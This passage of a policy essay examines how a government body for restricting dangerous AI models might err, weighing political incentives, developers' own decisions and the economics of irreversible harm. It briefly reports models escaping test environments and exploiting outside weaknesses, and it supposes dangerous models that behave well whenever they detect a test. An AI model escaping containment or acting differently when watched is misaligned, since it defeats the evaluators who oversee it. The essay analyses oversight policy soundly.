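Public opinion would also favour restriction. Podcast host Rob Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling in which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Four in five want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, with a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI. An official who restricted a harmless model could expect a good deal of sympathy. But people who dislike AI in general may still be angry when they lose a model they use at work, as some were when the government suspended Fable 5.

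Incidents also put pressure on the body to raise more alarms. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) says that the state proposed emergency shutdown powers after dozens of cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. After any further case, legislators would ask the body why it had cleared the model. But incidents are also evidence of danger, so a body that raised more alarms after them might simply be learning.

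Officials could also overstate a danger by leaving people's best response out of a worst-case scenario, a mistake that Carpenter and Ezell warn against. If a model can find flaws in software, for example, defenders can use it to repair them before attackers exploit them. Carpenter and Ezell also describe the opposite mistake, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened.

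Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, attacked Dario Amodei's proposals for legislation on these grounds. He complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI with human wishes but nothing about aligning the officials who would be able to switch it off (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). Le Pogam was right that officials have interests of their own, but he did not show that those interests would always favour switching AI off.

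### Why they might hesitate instead

An AI developer knows immediately what a restriction is costing it and can publicize that cost. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* calls the sale the biggest initial offering in history. If a threshold body held back one of Anthropic's models now, the share price would probably react within minutes. The people a dangerous model might harm don't yet know who they are. Leaver's theory that regulators avoid complaints therefore predicts that officials would be too lenient.

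One complication is that the developers keep asking for limits. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other. On 30 November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). These companies may complain less about restrictions than drug companies do.

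But a firm can want a rule that binds all its rivals and still resist a hold on its own product. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, officials would first have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could halt a model on its own. The following month Amodei asked for broader powers, including one to block training. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called his plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that small companies can't (Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026)). If Sacks is right, a body might be lenient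 with the firms that helped design it and strict with others.

Competition with China gives officials another reason to hesitate before raising an alarm. President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Sacks predicted in August that models would queue for approval like drivers at an American licensing office, and that China would win as a result (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). An official who raised a false alarm could therefore be accused of helping China win, a much more serious charge than wasting a company's money.

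Some of this pressure is legitimate, because losing a lead over an authoritarian state could do real harm. Amodei says that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build the next one. If that wait stopped all progress and China did not match it, it would use up between a sixth and a half of the lead, but in practice it would stop only part of the work. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the United States has other ways to slow China down.

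A threshold body might also miss dangers because it depended on the developers for information. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, accept that companies hold much of the relevant expertise and propose that governments check their claims. Such checks are difficult. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points to Amodei's admission about Anthropic's risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The blogger thezvi doubts that anyone can write a reporting requirement that a determined company couldn't game. He also says that the outside evaluators let in by laboratories are not getting the full "employee-like access" they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

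Carpenter and Ezell point out that even if a regulator saw every result and nobody lied, it could still be misled because the tests might miss the warning signs.

Suppose that in the example a third of the dangerous models behave well whenever they detect a test. Test A then catches 60% of the dangerous models instead of 90%. It misses 1.6 of them, the same number as Test B, but still raises 5.4 false alarms. A body using this test would restrict too many harmless models and let through too many dangerous ones, so both its critics and its defenders could cite cases in their favor.

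### What developers have decided about their own models

AI companies already make threshold decisions, although they lose sales if they are too strict. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of dangerous ability, "High" and "Critical". In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High for biological risk, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice do severe harm. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* classified that model as High for hacking ability, also as a precaution.

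In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls. OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. It began releasing the model two days later but reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group.

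OpenAI was therefore applying a rule-out standard by choice. It later judged that its suspicion about Astra had been correct. Nobody has shown whether the earlier High models were past the threshold, so we can't say how many false alarms the policy has produced. But these findings led only to more safeguards or to restrictions on who could use certain abilities, and none kept a model off the market permanently. OpenAI might have been much slower to call Astra Critical if doing so had meant never selling the model.

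In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed them. In June 2026, its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The two statements are consistent, because helping capable attackers is different from being able to create a new weapon. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran the assessment and stood to gain from the result. An independent body might have reached the same conclusion, and outsiders would have had more reason to believe it.

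Both companies have also delayed models. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. In November he announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to protect it better against theft and to improve its alignment. The column by VandeHei and Allen, reprinted in Ya Libnan, cites a report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models can no longer be released safely. These employees have a financial interest in releasing models, so if an independent body reached the same view, fear of blame would not be the obvious explanation.

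Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives Anthropic little credit for the six-week delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training begins. Finished products kept arriving on schedule. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay became news, which suggests that a reputation for caution can be valuable, although index funds buying the stock may explain some of the rise. Tech Trenches accepts that something was postponed, because Anthropic disclosed a delay to investors in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned there that safety measures could slow it relative to its competitors.

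The developers' record is therefore reasonable evidence that well-informed people with something to lose sometimes think it right to act before they are sure. It is much weaker evidence of the right loss ratio, because a company doesn't bear all the harm from a miss or all the losses from a delay.

### Does irreversible harm justify strictness?

Most false alarms can be reversed. Fable 5's users, for example, got it back after 19 days. The effects of a missed alarm may be permanent. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them and nobody can recover every copy. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a British parliamentary report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release among the gaps in current law. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can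 restrict it within hours, provided somebody notices the problem in time. The body should therefore apply a stricter test before weights are published than before an ordinary launch.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman examined this kind of decision in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology makes every industry that adopts it more productive, but it might turn out to be disastrous, and some industries would then be unable to stop using it. Society learns about the danger over time, and the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, speeding up as reassuring evidence accumulates. If the possible damage grows along with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because society has more to lose by committing too early. Firms that don't pay for all the damage will adopt it too quickly.

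This argument supports caution, but not restricting everything. Delay is useful in their model because people learn about the risk in the meantime, as in Carpenter's account of drug review. If a hold on an AI model produces no new evidence, irreversibility alone doesn't justify extending the hold.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, considers the extreme case in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). Suppose that using AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. At some point people will be rich enough to stop taking the risk. In his simplest model, they should stop when:

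value of a year of life, in years of consumption = growth rate / annual risk

Here the right-hand side is 10. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth about six years of consumption today, and that this figure rises as people get richer. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, people should continue for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a risk of about 4%. Both assumptions are common in economics.

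Jones also finds that if AI doubled life expectancy, even people who cared little about extra consumption would accept a risk of roughly one in four, because they would be risking their lives for the chance to live longer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates that if superintelligence would raise people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, those now alive would gain on average from building it unless the chance of disaster exceeded 97%.

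Bostrom does not rule out delay. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Even if superintelligence would have saved them all, a month's delay would save as many lives as it lost, in expectation, if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 0.06 percentage points. That is a small reduction for a month of effective safety work to achieve. Bostrom also leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct. Counting them would justify much longer delays.

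In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from the value Americans place on preventing one death, which is about $10 million as implied by their choices about dangerous jobs and safer cars. At that value, spending about $300 billion, or 1% of a year's national output, would be worthwhile if it reduced every American's chance of dying by about one in ten thousand. Jones concludes that spending more than 1% of output on reducing AI's existential risk would be justified in most versions of his model.

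These studies concern AI as a whole. A threshold body would usually be delaying only one model, and the published estimates of what that costs are rough. In 2025, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to go without generative AI for a month. The average was $98, which implies that the technology was worth about $97 billion a year to the country's users, beyond what they paid for it. The consultancy McKinsey estimated in 2023 that generative AI could eventually add between $2.6 trillion and $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. Either figure would overstate the loss from delaying one new model, since people could keep using existing ones.

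Suppose a new model increases the benefit to American users by a fifth. A false alarm that delays it for a month then costs about $1.6 billion. Suppose also that one in ten dangerous models that the body misses leads to a disaster, since a model can be capable of harm without anyone using it to cause harm.

- If the disaster does $1 billion of damage, a miss costs $100 million on average, or about 0.06 false alarms. The body should restrict nothing, because even Test B is worth using only above a ratio of 0.15.
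- If the disaster does $1 trillion of damage, a miss costs $100 billion, or about 62 false alarms. The body should use Test A.
- If the disaster could kill a large part of humanity, the ratio is far above 76.5. The body should restrict everything until it has a better test.

The fifth and the one in ten are invented, but the example shows why critics and defenders can disagree so completely about the same alarm. Irreversible harm justifies a strict test only for the few dangers that could be enormous. A body that applied that test to every danger a model might pose would fire too often, even if its officials had no fear of blame.

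### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The remedy with the best record is a choice of restrictions instead of a simple yes or no. European airspace closed far less in 2011 than in 2010, partly because officials could allow flights through thin ash. American health officials added a warning to the main Covid vaccines instead of suspending them, and the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 before it released Fable 5 to everybody. Milder restrictions make false alarms less harmful, so the body can be more alert. If an alarm delays a model for six months, Test A is better than Test B once a miss does 4.2 times as much harm as a six-month false alarm. If the delay is only one month, that threshold falls to 0.7 times the harm of a six-month false alarm.

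California's proposals include a version of this. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw a shutdown order once the immediate danger had passed. But half-measures can become permanent, as some of the FDA's accelerated approvals did.

The ten-day vaccine pause is fairly good evidence for setting a review date, at least when new facts can arrive before it. Deadlines for finishing a review are riskier, since drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems. A deadline also needs a default outcome. If a model may go on sale when time runs out, an overloaded body will miss dangers, and if the restriction continues, officials can prolong it by doing nothing. For an ordinary launch, it would be sensible to let the restriction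 lapse unless the body publishes a reason to renew it. Publishing weights by mistake can't be undone, so the default there should be to wait. Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified agency could extend the initial 60 to 90 days, so a limit on extensions would matter as much as the original period.

Some evidence suggests that stating a standard of proof helps, since European airspace reopened under an agreed ash limit. But a standard helps only if a safe product can meet it. Japan's rule on active faults was also clear, yet geologists may never be able to satisfy it.

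Anthropic's draft bill specifies how much harm would justify blocking a model, but its phrase "foreseeable and imminent" leaves open how probable that harm must be, and the decision rule requires both numbers. The word "imminent" could also rule out blocking a model that thieves might steal now and use a year later. California would require "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, which leaves officials similar room for judgment. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has proposed an international authority modelled on drug control, to which companies would submit evidence of benefits as well as harms (Libnanews' *AI*). That would at least give officials a reason to consider the benefits lost to a restriction, although companies would have a strong incentive to exaggerate them.

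Another proposal is to have scientists decide whether a model is past the threshold and somebody else decide how to respond. The evidence is indirect. In 2009 the WHO's declaration of a pandemic automatically activated vaccine contracts, and in 2014 its officials delayed an Ebola declaration partly because they feared the consequences. OpenAI's treatment of Astra also suggests that people will report a danger more readily when the report alone doesn't determine the response. But governments can ignore a finding that doesn't oblige them to act, as many did in early 2020.

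Under Anthropic's draft bill, an independent evaluator would report an imminent risk within 72 hours, the Commerce Department would decide whether to seek a suspension, and a judge would decide whether to grant it. Suppose the evaluator uses Test A, and the department and the judge each act on 90% of the true alarms that reach them and half of the false ones. False alarms fall from 5.4 to about 1.4, but missed dangers rise from 0.4 to about 1.1. The extra steps are an improvement only if a miss does less harm than about six false alarms, so they would make the system too lenient for the largest dangers.

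Appeals have the same difficulty. Under California's plan, a shutdown would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to lift it. This suits emergencies better than Anthropic's draft, which would leave the model running while the judge considered the case. But developers will appeal against false alarms, while hardly anybody will appeal when the body misses a real danger, so a right of appeal for developers alone would gradually push the body towards leniency. Japanese courts have shut down reactors that the regulator had approved, which shows that appeals can also push towards caution if the law lets outsiders bring them. An AI body could give its evaluators the right to challenge a decision to clear a model, though no such system has been tried for AI.

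The least tested remedy is a published review of both kinds of error. California would require an investigation after every shutdown order, but not after a decision to leave a model alone. Officials would learn about their false alarms but would not learn about their misses until something went wrong. The body could retest a random sample of cleared models with newer methods. But of the 37 or so models that Test B would clear, only between one and two would be dangerous. Retesting ten of them would find a dangerous one only about a third of the time, even if the new test were perfect, so the public would learn very little from a clean result about whether the body was missing dangers. The body would need to retest nearly all of them, which might be affordable with 40 models but would be slow.
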